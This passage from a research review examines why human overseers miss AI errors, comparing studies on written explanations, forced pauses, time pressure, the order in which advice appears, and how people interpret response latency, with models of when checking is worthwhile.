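| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

People without written explanations opened more of the evidence, but all three groups told right verdicts from wrong ones about equally well (d′, calculated from the group averages, is close to 1 in each). This fits the idea that people use a summary to save effort and turn to the documents when they don't have one. Some participants said that comparing the explanation with the evidence helped them spot errors in the AI's reasoning.

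However, the experiment can't show that access to evidence reduced overreliance, because every group had it. It also doesn't rule out that the written reasons did harm. Each group judged about 280 wrong verdicts, so even if those judgments were independent, the reasons could have made participants use wrong verdicts more often, by as much as 12 percentage points. Participants also never had to find the right answer themselves, so the experiment did not measure whether they could recover from a wrong verdict.

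More encouragingly, nearly two-thirds of participants opened both evidence documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier question-answering experiment in which people clicked at least one external link only 22–28% of the time. Putting the evidence on the same screen probably helped, although the fact-checking task may also have made people more careful.

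Evidence that is easy to check can even make the AI unnecessary. In trial sessions, participants had to decide whether the claims were true, and they often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers therefore asked participants to decide whether to use the AI's verdict instead, and limited them to five minutes per claim.

### Misjudged odds and unnoticed lapses

Other experiments seem to contradict the maze results. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) found that explanations based on the features of a case reduced overreliance for easy decisions but not for hard ones. In *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance* (Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues, 2024), 34 people identified objects in noisy images while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. When the recordings indicated a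 low mental workload, people relied on the AI appropriately, and the team outperformed both the person and the AI working alone. People were prone to overreliance when their workload was high. Heatmap explanations made no significant difference in either case.

The rule can reconcile these findings because the tasks are hard in different ways. A large maze takes a lot of effort to check (high c), but a person who follows the path will almost certainly find the fault (high d). A noisy image may still look like more than one object however long someone studies it (low d). An explanation of the maze lowers c while d stays high. A heatmap on a noisy image leaves d low, so checking is worth little even when it is easy.

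Skitka's flight simulator study is harder to reconcile with the rule. Students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions, although they doubted its reliability and could check the gauges at a glance. Under the rule, they should have checked unless they cared almost nothing about errors. A defender of the rule can reply that the students were busy tracking a target, so looking away would have interfered with that task as well as taken time.

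People may check when checking takes little enough effort, but almost any result fits this rule if researchers infer the effort from whether people check. In an exploratory analysis of the medium mazes, explanations made less difference to people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that such people benefited more from explanations. The rule can fit both findings, because someone who enjoys thinking might check without an explanation and gain little from one, or read it more closely and gain a lot. To test the rule, researchers would have to measure the effort of checking separately, for instance by timing people who have to check.

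The rule can also describe people's choices accurately when those choices are bad, because p and d are beliefs, which may be wrong. An overseer who rarely checks finds few errors and may conclude that there are few to find, which gives them even less reason to check. Short experience can also mislead. A system that is right 95% of the time has about a 36% chance of getting 20 outputs in a row right. An overseer who sees such a run and estimates the system's accuracy at 99% will value a check at seven seconds when it is worth 36.

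People can overestimate d too. Some programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues felt confident after running checks that could not have revealed the defect. Making such checks easier would encourage people to run them more often without helping them catch more errors.

Some professionals would rather have better information about p than an explanation of each case. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians did not have time for explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. This request is reasonable if checking each case takes a lot of effort, but the validation may provide little evidence of how well the tool works for an unusual patient.

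People don't necessarily decide consciously whether to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues call overreliance an "unconscious strategic choice" in *When Do XAI Methods Work?* (2022), an earlier account of the first maze study. An overseer who has gradually come to accept everything may still believe they are checking, so they may not start again when a software update makes the system less accurate or when an error would do more harm than usual. Asking them to check more carefully may achieve little, but a visible fault or evidence on the same screen can help even if they haven't noticed that they stopped checking.

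## Do people miss errors because they think too fast?

The case for slowing decisions draws on dual-process theory, which psychologists have tested mostly with reasoning puzzles. Puzzles are useful for this because researchers know in advance which wrong answer will tempt participants and can control how long participants have to think.

### What the theory predicts

Daniel Kahneman popularised dual-process theory in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), and the psychologists Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich set out an influential academic version in 2013. Fast thinking is automatic and uses little working memory. It produces an answer, which the person may then correct by thinking slowly. But slow thinking takes effort, which people tend to avoid, so they often keep the first answer.

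The usual example comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The right answer is five cents, but ten cents comes to mind easily. If the ball cost ten cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. According to the theory, people who get this right usually think of ten cents first and then correct themselves.

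Kahneman, Evans and Stanovich don't claim that fast thinking is always wrong or slow thinking always right. The theory concerns cases where a tempting answer conflicts with the correct one. For an overseer, that means an output that looks right but isn't, and the tempting answer is to accept it. Applied to oversight, the theory implies that:

- Explanations should help only once something else has made the overseer think.
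- A delay should raise the recovery rate if overseers use the time to think and already know enough to find the error.
- Time pressure should lead people to give the tempting wrong answer more often, rather than to make more errors of every kind.
- People who catch an error should usually have been inclined to accept the output at first.

### Timing people on reasoning puzzles

*Manipulating response times in the cognitive reflection test* (Bilancini, Boncinelli and Celadin, 2024) reports an experiment in which 598 people took a six-question version of the test online. Some had 30 seconds per question, some had to wait 60 seconds before they could enter an answer, and the rest had no time constraint. The table gives the percentages implied by the published regressions.

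| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-second limit | 36% | 44% | 20% |
| No constraint | 43% | 43% | 14% |
| 60-second wait | 49% | 39% | 12% |

The wait raised the share of correct answers by six percentage points, as the theory predicts, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 13 points after accounting for each person answering six questions. Bilancini and colleagues also report that the wait helped men but not women, though the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant.

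The result for the time limit is harder to reconcile with the theory. People under the time limit gave the tempting answer about as often as everyone else, and nearly all of their extra mistakes were of other kinds. Bilancini and colleagues suggest that the limit may have confused people, and that some may have misread the question. Alternatively, the tempting answers may be a poor measure of intuition.

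Isler and Yilmaz (2022), in *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*, compared waiting with other ways of making people think. They randomly assigned 3,667 people to 18 conditions and gave them five questions, three from the reflection test and two similar ones. The table shows average scores for some of the conditions, calculated from the published distributions.

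| Condition | Median time per question | Correct out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5-second limit | 7 seconds | 1.5 |
| No intervention | 18 seconds | 2.2 |
| 10-second wait | 20 seconds | 2.2 |
| 20-second wait | 28 seconds | 2.3 |
| 20 pence per correct answer | 21 seconds | 2.5 |
| Written reasons for each answer | 78 seconds | 2.5 |
| Short training beforehand | 23 seconds | 2.7 |
| Long training beforehand | 25 seconds | 3.2 |

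Neither the 10-second nor the 20-second wait had a detectable effect. The 10-second wait was a weak test because people already took about 18 seconds without one. The 20-second wait added about ten seconds to the time people took. The confidence interval for its effect includes a gain of about six percentage points, which is what Bilancini and colleagues found for a one-minute wait. The two experiments are therefore compatible, and both suggest that a wait alone has a small effect at most.

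The long training had by far the largest effect. People answered three questions demonstrating common biases, read explanations of the right answers and summarised what they had learned. They then spent slightly less time on each test question than people with the 20-second wait, but got almost one more right out of five. They knew what kind of mistake to watch for, and each screen had a prompt to reconsider their first answer. For an overseer, the closest equivalent would be practice with the mistakes a particular system tends to make.

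Written justification took much longer and helped less. Isler and Yilmaz also cite studies in which asking people to justify their decisions had no effect or made the decisions worse.

People may also believe they are thinking harder without getting better results. Participants whom Isler and Yilmaz told to rely on reason reported much more reflection than the control group (0.93 standard deviations), but scored almost the same. In *It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026), 98 people checked factual claims with advice in eight styles. Step-by-step explanations and plain statements of the key fact were associated with the largest gains in accuracy, but only the step-by-step explanations also encouraged deeper reflection. This comparison is rough because each style of advice came with a different set of five claims.

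### Correct answers that come at once

If people reach correct answers by overriding tempting wrong ones, their first answers should usually be wrong. Bago and De Neys (2017) tested this in *Fast logic?* by asking people to answer each problem twice. People first gave whatever answer came to mind, then saw the problem again and answered with no time limit.

In one task, people judged probabilities. For example, a group contains 995 IT technicians and five boxers, and someone picked at random is described as "strong". The stereotype suggests a boxer, but a technician is far more likely because the group has so many more of them. In the other task, people judged whether a conclusion followed logically from two premises. The conclusion was either believable but invalid or unbelievable but valid.

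Three of Bago and De Neys's four experiments made it harder to deliberate before the first answer. In one, people had three seconds to respond, about as long as another group had needed just to read a problem and click. In another, they had to remember a pattern of dots while answering. The last experiment combined the time limit and the memory task. The table shows average results for problems where the tempting answer was wrong.

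| First answer, then final answer | Probability problems | Logic problems |
|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Wrong, then right | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Right, then wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| Wrong, then wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |

About 75% of the correct final answers to probability problems, and 88% of those to logic problems, had been correct from the start. Given unlimited time to reconsider, people corrected only 15% of their wrong first answers on probability problems and 11% on logic problems. They also abandoned 10% of their correct first answers on probability problems and 8% on logic problems.

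Two findings suggest that the correct first answers were not just lucky guesses, even though each problem had two options and 46% of first answers to the logic problems were right, close to what guessing would produce. Bago and De Neys found that people gave correct first answers quickly and with high confidence. The deadline and the memory task also did not reduce the share of problems that people got right both times, though they should have if those answers required deliberation.

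*The Smart System 1* (Bago and De Neys, 2019) reports seven further studies that challenge the standard account of the bat-and-ball problem. *Reasoning and cognitive control fast and slow* describes a similar pattern in tests of attention, where people must ignore a distracting word or symbol.

Even the corrections people did make may overstate the value of a second look. In one condition of Isler and Yilmaz's study, people answered within five seconds and then reconsidered for at least ten. Their second answers were better than their first, but no better than those of people who answered once with no time limit, so reconsidering seems only to have undone the damage from rushing.

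*Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) argues that the standard theory also has a logical problem. If people need slow thinking to discover that a fast answer is wrong, they would have to think slowly before they could know they needed to, so they need some other signal. De Neys proposes that fast thinking can produce both the tempting answer and the correct one, and that people deliberate when the two feel about equally strong and leave them uncertain. Consistent with this, *The Psychologist*, the British Psychological Society's magazine, reports that people in the 2017 experiments spent longer reconsidering an answer, and changed it more often, when they were initially less confident in it.

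Suppose a tool reports no bleeding on a head scan. In De Neys's model, an experienced radiologist might sense at a glance that something is wrong, and the conflict with the tool's answer would prompt a closer look. A novice might not sense any conflict, and so would have no reason to think further. Experience would then help people notice when they need to think, as well as help them reach the right conclusion. A delay prompts everyone to stop, but the designer must decide which outputs should trigger it.

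Psychologists disagree about whether people sense their own errors in this way. Mata, Ferreira and Sherman (2013) argued that people who rely on intuition alone are aware only of the intuitive answer and don't notice any conflict. De Neys cites many studies in which people were slower and less confident when they gave an intuitive but wrong answer than when they solved problems without a conflict, but also a few that did not find this.

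*Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow* (2025) tested whether people spot a wrong word in a question, a task more like an overseer's. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. People could notice the error without deliberating, and those who missed it were still less confident in their answers. If overseers react similarly, a hospital could ask for a quick confidence rating and send the doubtful cases to a second reader. But confidence is not always a reliable warning, since the programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues were overconfident.

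### An account without two kinds of thinking

Another possibility is that people don't switch from fast to slow thinking at all but gradually accumulate evidence. Suppose someone has to choose between two answers after t seconds. Each second brings a little evidence, which favours the right answer by k on average but varies randomly around that average with a standard deviation of 1. After t seconds, the total has an average of kt and a standard deviation of √t. The person chooses correctly if the total is above zero, so

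accuracy = Φ(k√t)

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations from the middle.

With k = 0.1, increasing the time from 5 to 35 seconds raises accuracy from about 59% to 72%. Another 30 seconds raises it only to 79%. With k = 0, accuracy stays at 50% however long the person waits. If the evidence is misleading, as when a persuasive explanation supports a wrong answer, k is negative and accuracy falls with time. With k = −0.1, it drops from 41% at 5 seconds to 28% at 35 seconds.

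In this account, a delay increases the time, t, and a good explanation increases the quality of the evidence, k. Accuracy depends on k√t, so doubling the quality of the evidence improves accuracy as much as quadrupling the time.

Overseers usually expect the system to be right, so a simple extension of the model adds a starting bias, b, towards accepting the output. The agreement rate is then Φ(k√t + b/√t) and the recovery rate is Φ(k√t − b/√t). The table shows hypothetical results with b = 2.

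| Quality of evidence | Time | Agreement | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.1 | 5 seconds | 87% | 25% |
| k = 0.1 | 35 seconds | 82% | 60% |
| k = 0 | 5 seconds | 81% | 19% |
| k = 0 | 35 seconds | 63% | 37% |

When the evidence is useful, waiting greatly increases recovery and slightly reduces agreement. Forcing people to think had a similar effect in the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. Because waiting can also produce this effect, their result does not show that participants switched from fast to slow thinking. When there is no useful evidence, recovery still doubles, because random impressions gradually outweigh the initial lean. But agreement falls by the same amount, and the overseer is no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. Waiting would still look successful in a study that measured only overreliance.

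In *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure*, Kolvoort, Fisher and colleagues (2024) found that people reasoned less accurately about causes when they had less time. Accumulation and dual-process theory would both explain this, since both predict that rushing causes errors. Other findings could distinguish between the two theories.

The kinds of mistakes people make under time pressure can help distinguish dual-process theory from evidence accumulation. If a time limit stops people from correcting a tempting answer, as dual-process theory predicts, they should give that answer more often. If it leaves them with too little evidence, as accumulation predicts, their errors should be more random. Bilancini and colleagues found more errors other than the tempting answer, which favours accumulation. Isler and Yilmaz used shorter limits and found more errors of both kinds. When they gave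 people a memory task instead of a time limit, only the tempting errors increased. This favours dual-process theory, in which slow thinking needs working memory.

Researchers could also track how a person's opinion changes while they consider a case, by having them continuously move a slider to show which answer they favour. If people correct a first impression, the slider would stay near the tempting answer and then move suddenly, whereas if they gradually accumulate evidence, it would drift slowly and unevenly. The researchers would have to examine each person separately, because averaging sudden changes that happen at different times also produces a smooth curve.

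Hiding the case during the wait would further test whether people miss errors because they think too fast. People who already know enough to correct a hasty answer could still do so, but those who need more evidence would gain little, except from what they remember of the case.

Both accounts are hard to refute. Suitable values of k and b will fit many results after the fact. De Neys points out that dual-process theory does not specify how many seconds fast thinking lasts, so its defenders can always reply that people who answered correctly in three seconds had managed to deliberate. For the same reason, designers cannot use the theory to decide how long a delay should be.

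### People who enjoy thinking

If overseers miss errors because they avoid slow thinking, those who enjoy it should catch more. Researchers use questionnaires to measure this enjoyment, which they call need for cognition. Buçinca and colleagues divided their participants into high and low scorers and concluded that forcing functions mainly benefit high scorers.

When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of people who got both choices right from 2% to 11% among high scorers and from 3% to 6% among low scorers. Only the increase among high scorers was statistically significant, but that does not show that forcing helped them more. Judging by the published standard errors, the difference between the two increases could easily be due to chance.

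The two groups improved about equally on the easier part of the task, finding the ingredient that the AI had missed. High scorers went from 8% to 29% and low scorers from 9% to 26%. Forcing therefore seems to have prompted both groups to look at the plate. Low scorers may have done worse on the complete decision because they were less skilled at choosing a substitute, rather than less willing to think.

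A more recent analysis suggests the opposite. In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) combined data from two of their own experiments, in which 242 people decided on loan or job applications with advice from an AI. Some saw a local explanation, which showed how each feature of the application had affected the prediction. Others saw rules or a summary of how the model worked.

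Cau and Spano report that when the AI was wrong and expressed low confidence, people who scored low on enjoyment of thinking copied its answer 28% of the time with the rules or summary and 11% with a local explanation. For high scorers, the rates were 17% and 24%. Cau and Spano suggest that people who like thinking may engage more with an explanation and convince themselves that a wrong answer is right. If so, getting overseers to think harder about a one-sided explanation could lead them to accept more wrong answers.

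This reversal is based on only 133 decisions and was barely significant (p = .041). The coefficients published for the hiring task imply much higher rates of copying, between 62% and 81%, though in the same direction. Cau and Spano describe their measure of need for cognition in three ways, as a median split, a continuous score and a comparison of extremes, so it is unclear which produced the result. Because everyone saw some kind of explanation, the analysis can't show whether either kind was better or worse than none.

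The two findings don't directly contradict each other, since Buçinca and colleagues changed how people accessed an explanation and Cau and Spano changed what it contained. But neither finding is strong enough to justify choosing overseers, or adapting a system to them, based on their need for cognition.

### How much of the case for delay depends on the theory

Overseers who have only a few seconds should get more time, whichever account is right. Both accounts predict that rushing causes errors, and the timing experiments support this. In a large study cited by De Neys (Lawson, Larrick and Soll, 2020), limiting deliberation lowered accuracy on a range of reasoning tasks from 62% to 52%.

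Adding a pause to an unhurried decision is harder to justify without dual-process theory, especially if people get no new evidence during it. Without new evidence, a pause can help only if people would find the error by reconsidering what they already know, which they seldom did in Bago and De Neys's experiments.

Reconsidering can also introduce errors. If people corrected 15% of wrong first answers and abandoned 10% of right ones, as they did on the probability problems, reconsidering would improve accuracy only where about 40% or more of first answers were wrong. Few organisations would deploy a system that unreliable. These rates probably overstate how often people would reject correct outputs, because every problem included a tempting reason to abandon the right answer, and most correct outputs don't come with one. Even so, a delay that makes people doubt every output equally is a poor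 remedy for rare errors.

Forcing functions had a larger effect in the meal experiment than waiting had on the puzzles, perhaps because the tempting answers in the meal experiment came from the machine. People working alone never saw those wrong suggestions, whereas a puzzle's tempting answer comes from the person's own mind and is there from the start. Buçinca and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people decided better when they saw the AI's recommendation only after making their own decision. A delay before the output appears may therefore work by letting people form their own judgment, even a quick one, before the machine can influence it.

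## Does waiting help, or only the thinking done while waiting?

A delay gives an overseer time to think about the case, but it can also affect them in other ways. People may take a slow output as a sign that the system is struggling or has worked hard. They may also get annoyed, or start doing something else and lose track of the case.

These effects should change the agreement and recovery rates in different ways. If people use the time to look at the evidence, they should catch more wrong outputs without rejecting many more right ones. If they only take the delay as a sign of quality, they should accept both right and wrong outputs more often, or both less often, because both arrive equally late. If the delay distracts them, they may get worse at both accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones. Researchers can't distinguish these effects by only comparing a fast system with a slow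 one.

### Writers who worked for access and writers who waited

In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of thinking from the effect of waiting. They asked 398 people to write an essay on the four-day working week, using summaries of four sources. Each person then judged, without AI help, eight short AI-written passages about the same sources. Four of them misreported the evidence or drew a conclusion it didn't support.

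One group of writers had no AI, and another had a chatbot that would write text for them from the start. The other two groups began with a chatbot that gave guidance but would not write the essay. In one of these, writers unlocked text generation by stating a position and at least one argument for it. In the other, each writer was matched with someone in the unlocking group and waited the same amount of time for text generation, however little they wrote in the meantime.

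The last column of the table comes from the published rates at which people spotted and classified flaws.

| Help while writing | Writing time | Judging time | Flawed passages spotted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 22.6 min | 21.0 min | 45% |
| Text generation from the start | 23.3 min | 22.2 min | 49% |
| Text generation after a matched time | 27.6 min | 20.3 min | 53% |
| Text generation after developing an argument | 28.0 min | 17.4 min | 49% |

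Accuracy over all eight passages ranged from 61.6% to 66.4%, with no significant differences between groups. Each group made about 800 judgments, so a real difference of about five points could have gone undetected.

The people who had developed an argument first judged the passages faster, but they had spent longer writing than people with immediate access, and total time did not differ significantly across the groups. Su and colleagues suggest that the early effort helped these people understand the material, which saved time later.

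This explanation is doubtful because the group without AI had to do all the thinking themselves and so should also have been quick, but they took 21 minutes. Developing an argument in conversation with the chatbot may have helped. Writers in the unlocking group sent it an average of 7.7 prompts, compared with 5.4 in the matched group and 3.4 among those with immediate access. About four in five of the unlocking group's prompts asked for guidance rather than text.

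The unlocking and matched groups spotted and correctly classified nearly the same share of all the flawed passages, 44% and 45%. The unlocking group correctly classified a larger share of the flaws they spotted (90%, compared with 84% in the matched group and 78% with immediate access), but these percentages leave out the flaws that people missed.

The matched group is a weak control for waiting. Su and colleagues recruited it after the other three groups and randomly assigned people only among those three. Of the 94 people in the matched group, 34 submitted their essays without ever getting text generation. A software fault stopped the timer for 14, another 12 finished before it was due to unlock, and the other 8 were matched to a writer who never unlocked it. Everyone in the matched group could also use the chatbot's guidance throughout, so they were not simply waiting.

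The experiment is also an indirect test of oversight, because the delay affected the writing task and not the passages people later judged. If the difference in speed is real, working on the material first may reduce the time needed to check outputs about it, but the experiment gives no reason to expect people to catch more errors.

The best time to provide help may also depend on how much time people have. Su and colleagues report that Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) found early access to a language model supported critical thinking under time pressure but could impair it when people had enough time.

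### Physicians who gave up correct answers

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether forming an independent view protects people from a failing AI. They asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They describe the participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Half saw the AI's classification before they listened. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the AI's classification and could listen again and change their answer.

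All participants read that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the sound and the on-screen trace also came from different recordings, which gave participants another clue that something was wrong.

Accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, and answering before seeing the AI's answer did not improve it overall. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, participants who answered first were correct 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

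The published means and standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval for that gap from 27 points worse for the answer-first group to 2 points better. The gap changed significantly across the blocks (p = .037), but that doesn't establish a difference in the last block. The experiment therefore does not prove that answering first did harm, but it makes a large benefit unlikely in these conditions.

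A lack of independent thought can't explain the answer-first group's errors. Their unaided answers were about equally accurate in all four blocks, and from the second block onwards were more accurate than the answers they gave with the AI's help. They must often have found the right answer and then abandoned it.

This was reasonable if they believed what they had read about the AI. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time alone, the AI is right 96% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 22% of cases, and the AI will be right in about 86% of those disagreements. More time to think about a single heart sound does little to change that calculation, because the physician would need a reason to doubt the 96% figure.

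Answering before seeing the AI's answer should have helped participants notice when the AI became less reliable, because they could track how often they disagreed with it. For example, a physician might expect to disagree with the AI on about two recordings in ten, but with an AI that was always wrong on about eight in ten. Participants who saw the AI's answer first had no independent answers to compare. Yet when asked directly, only 33% of the answer-first group reported noticing that the AI had become less reliable, compared with 42% of the other group. Participants' confidence in their own answers fell faster than their trust in the AI. Software that counted disagreements might have helped them more than extra time.

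The order of events may also have mattered. Participants who saw the AI's answer first had to listen to the recording afterwards, whereas those who answered first could change their answer without listening again. If so, going back to the evidence after seeing the advice might work better than committing to an answer beforehand, but Schlicker and colleagues did not test this.

Physicians in the skin-image experiment by Xu and colleagues deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* concludes from such results that doctors need to think for themselves first to catch the AI's errors. The skin-image and heart-sound findings may be compatible, because the extra deference to the skin-image AI was greatest with written explanations, while the heart-sound AI only classified each recording as normal or abnormal. Thinking first may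 protect people from a persuasive argument but not from a misleading claim about accuracy.

### What people infer from a slow answer

A delay can change people's opinion of an output before they have thought about its content. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* reports lower trust in slow algorithms, but in one of its seven studies, delay made a larger difference to ratings of a human colleague. The 486 participants imagined they were sales officers and rated predictions that had come quickly or slowly. They rated the colleague's slow predictions as much more accurate than the quick ones (4.85 against 3.34 on a seven-point scale), and an algorithm's slow predictions as slightly less accurate than its quick ones (4.69 against 4.91).

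Participants took slowness as a sign of effort from both the colleague and the algorithm, but counted it only in the colleague's favor. Most thought predicting sales was hard for a person and easy for an algorithm. In two smaller studies, the researchers told participants that some predictions were difficult because little information was available. Participants rated slow answers as more accurate than quick ones for those predictions.

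The bad impression made by slow predictions also seems to grow with experience. Another study had 236 people rate an algorithm's predictions for 12 football matches. Those told the predictions had come quickly rated the first and last almost the same, at about 4.75. Those told they had come slowly rated the first at 4.33 and the last at 3.96. However, participants in these studies only read about the delays, in phrases such as "after a long pause", and did not have to wait themselves.

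In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people used a chatbot for writing or advice, with a delay of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before each answer began. People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful (5.76 out of 7) than those who waited 9 or 20 seconds (6.09 and 6.11). Ratings of trust did not differ significantly. The software held back answers that the same model had already started to produce, so the longer waits did not come from extra work by the model.

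These findings are consistent if people judge a delay by how hard they think the task is. Drafting text or giving advice may seem hard enough for a chatbot to need time, and 43 of the 140 people who noticed a delay thought the AI was thinking or processing. If this explanation is right, a 20-second pause could make an overseer more suspicious of a sales forecast but less suspicious of a written recommendation.

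How an answer appears may matter more than how long it takes. *Worth the Wait?* analysed votes on a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. When a model had answered a question before, the website sometimes showed its stored answer all at once instead of generating a new one word by word. The same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared word by word and 29% when it appeared all at once. Voters also called the instant version superficial or incorrect more often.

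Among answers that appeared gradually on the screen, voters showed no detectable preference for slower ones. The estimates rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points for each doubling of the wait. These results are a better guide to ordinary use than the laboratory ratings, because heavy load on the companies running the models caused the waits and voters were asking their own questions. But they were choosing the answer they preferred, and the analysis doesn't show whether timing affected their ability to find mistakes.

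An overseer's impression of an AI doesn't help them tell right outputs from wrong ones if it applies equally to both, but it can still change how many they accept. This makes the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues harder to interpret, because people in the waiting group saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the message may have changed their opinion of the AI.

A designer could reduce this problem by giving the real reason for the pause. For example, a hospital could tell clinicians that they have 30 seconds to examine a scan before the finding appears. Researchers could measure the effect of the stated reason by varying it while keeping the wait the same. They could then keep the reason the same and compare people who see the scan during the wait with people who see a blank screen.

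### Annoyance and distraction

Few people seem to use an empty wait to think. In the study by Tan and colleagues, 140 people noticed a delay, but only five described using it productively, for instance to plan their next question or reread the instructions. All five had waited nine seconds. However, the participants Park and colleagues interviewed said they used the wait to think about the task. They were judging images, whereas someone waiting for a chatbot's draft may have nothing to examine yet.

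People did not find the waits especially annoying. About 45% of those who noticed a delay said it made little or no difference, and only 7% described it as frustrating or disruptive. Another 14% wondered whether something was wrong with the system or their connection. These people were paid to do three short tasks, so someone with 200 cases to clear might be less patient. Tan and colleagues also cite long-standing design guidance that attention drifts after about ten seconds, far less than a 30-second pause.

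Delays may also discourage checking. About 9% of those who noticed a delay changed how they used the chatbot, for example by putting more into each prompt or asking fewer questions. In *Worth the Wait?*, each doubling of the wait for the first answer made a visitor 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question. Overseers often check an AI agent's work by asking it follow-up questions, so a delay on every reply could lead them to ask fewer. Delaying only the button that approves the work would avoid this problem.

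In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026), 24 people tried six ways of making a chatbot less convenient. One revealed the chatbot's answer for only 15 seconds at a time, and another required people to draft their own answer first. All six increased workload and the time people took, and made people feel that the finished text was more their own. The effects on how well people remembered the material were less consistent.

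Chen and Gero also considered making people wait a long time for each answer, but dropped the idea because it might feel punitive. They conclude that obstacles help when people put the extra effort into the task, and get in the way when the effort goes into meeting the software's requirements. Requiring reviewers to type a reason before approving an output could help or get in the way, depending on whether they reread the output or paste in the same sentence every time.

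The experiment by Su and colleagues suggests that people will tolerate extra work that has a clear purpose. Writers who had to develop an argument reported more effort than those with immediate access (5.15 versus 4.47 out of 7), but not significantly more frustration or disruption.

### When people have too little time

If delays help by giving people time to examine the evidence, time pressure should make them depend more on the machine.

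In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In each session, participants had only ten seconds each for half of the images.

With unlimited time, participants gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.41 and their own earlier estimate a weight of 0.57. Under time pressure, the weights were 0.48 and 0.50. A separate measure of reliance on the AI also rose, from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1 (p = .017).

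Relying more on the AI under time pressure can be reasonable when people's own judgment gets worse and the AI's does not. Participants working alone were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points with unlimited time and 15.3 under time pressure. With the AI, their average error rose only from 11.7 to 12.2 points, so the AI seems to have made up for some of the lost time.

The researchers also counted how often a wrong AI estimate accompanied a change from a right answer to a wrong one. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. Such changes occurred in 19 of 280 cases (7%) with time pressure and 19 of 280 without it. With so few cases, time pressure could have raised or lowered the rate by about four percentage points without the experiment detecting it. No participants repeated the task without AI, so some of the changes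 may have happened because people's estimates vary from one attempt to the next.

Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made these reversals more severe, because the average error among them rose from 19.4 to 27.8 points. But each average comes from only 19 cases with widely varying errors, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The increase in reliance is better supported. Earlier research is mixed, and Rosbach and colleagues cite one experiment in which time pressure made people depend more on automation and another in which it made them depend less.

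A delay of about a second may help just by letting people look before the advice arrives. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026) had 17 people watch a simulated drone flight in poor light and decide within 2.5 seconds whether each object was a target. An AI gave its answer by colouring a marker on the object. In some blocks it answered at once and was right 78% of the time, and in others it answered after 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90% of the time.

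| AI | Agreement | Recovery | AI alone | Person and AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, less accurate | 87.1% | 50.2% | 78% | 79% |
| Slow, more accurate | 90.3% | 61.1% | 90% | 87% |

Both rates were higher with the slow AI, as expected if people used the extra second to look at the object. The last column, which applies the team-accuracy formula to the published rates, shows that people still made the slow AI's results slightly worse because it made so few errors for them to correct.

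The experiment can't show that the delay caused the difference, because the slow AI was also more accurate. People usually follow a more accurate system more readily, even when it is wrong, so accuracy alone doesn't obviously explain the higher recovery rate. But the slow AI was designed to make fewer errors, about 15 per person compared with 33 for the fast one, and some of them may have been easier to spot. Baker and colleagues also describe the blocks inconsistently, in one place as alternating between low and high workload and in another as differing only in the AI. Their claims about teams of up to eight people come from simulations that combined these 17 people's answers.

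Some participants may have avoided the slow AI's errors simply by answering before they saw its advice. That would still be useful to a designer who wants independent judgments, but a person who never sees the advice can't benefit from it.

### Delaying only the doubtful outputs

Rosbach and colleagues also cite an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues (2022), in which people predicted students' performance with an AI's advice. People moved further from the AI's answer when they had more time or knew more about the subject. If time helps people depart from the AI's answer, it's most useful when that answer is likely to be wrong. A designer could therefore delay only the system's low-confidence outputs.

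The agreement and recovery rates show when this would raise accuracy. Suppose a delay increases the recovery rate by ΔR and reduces the agreement rate by ΔA. For a group of outputs on which the system's accuracy is p, the delay helps if

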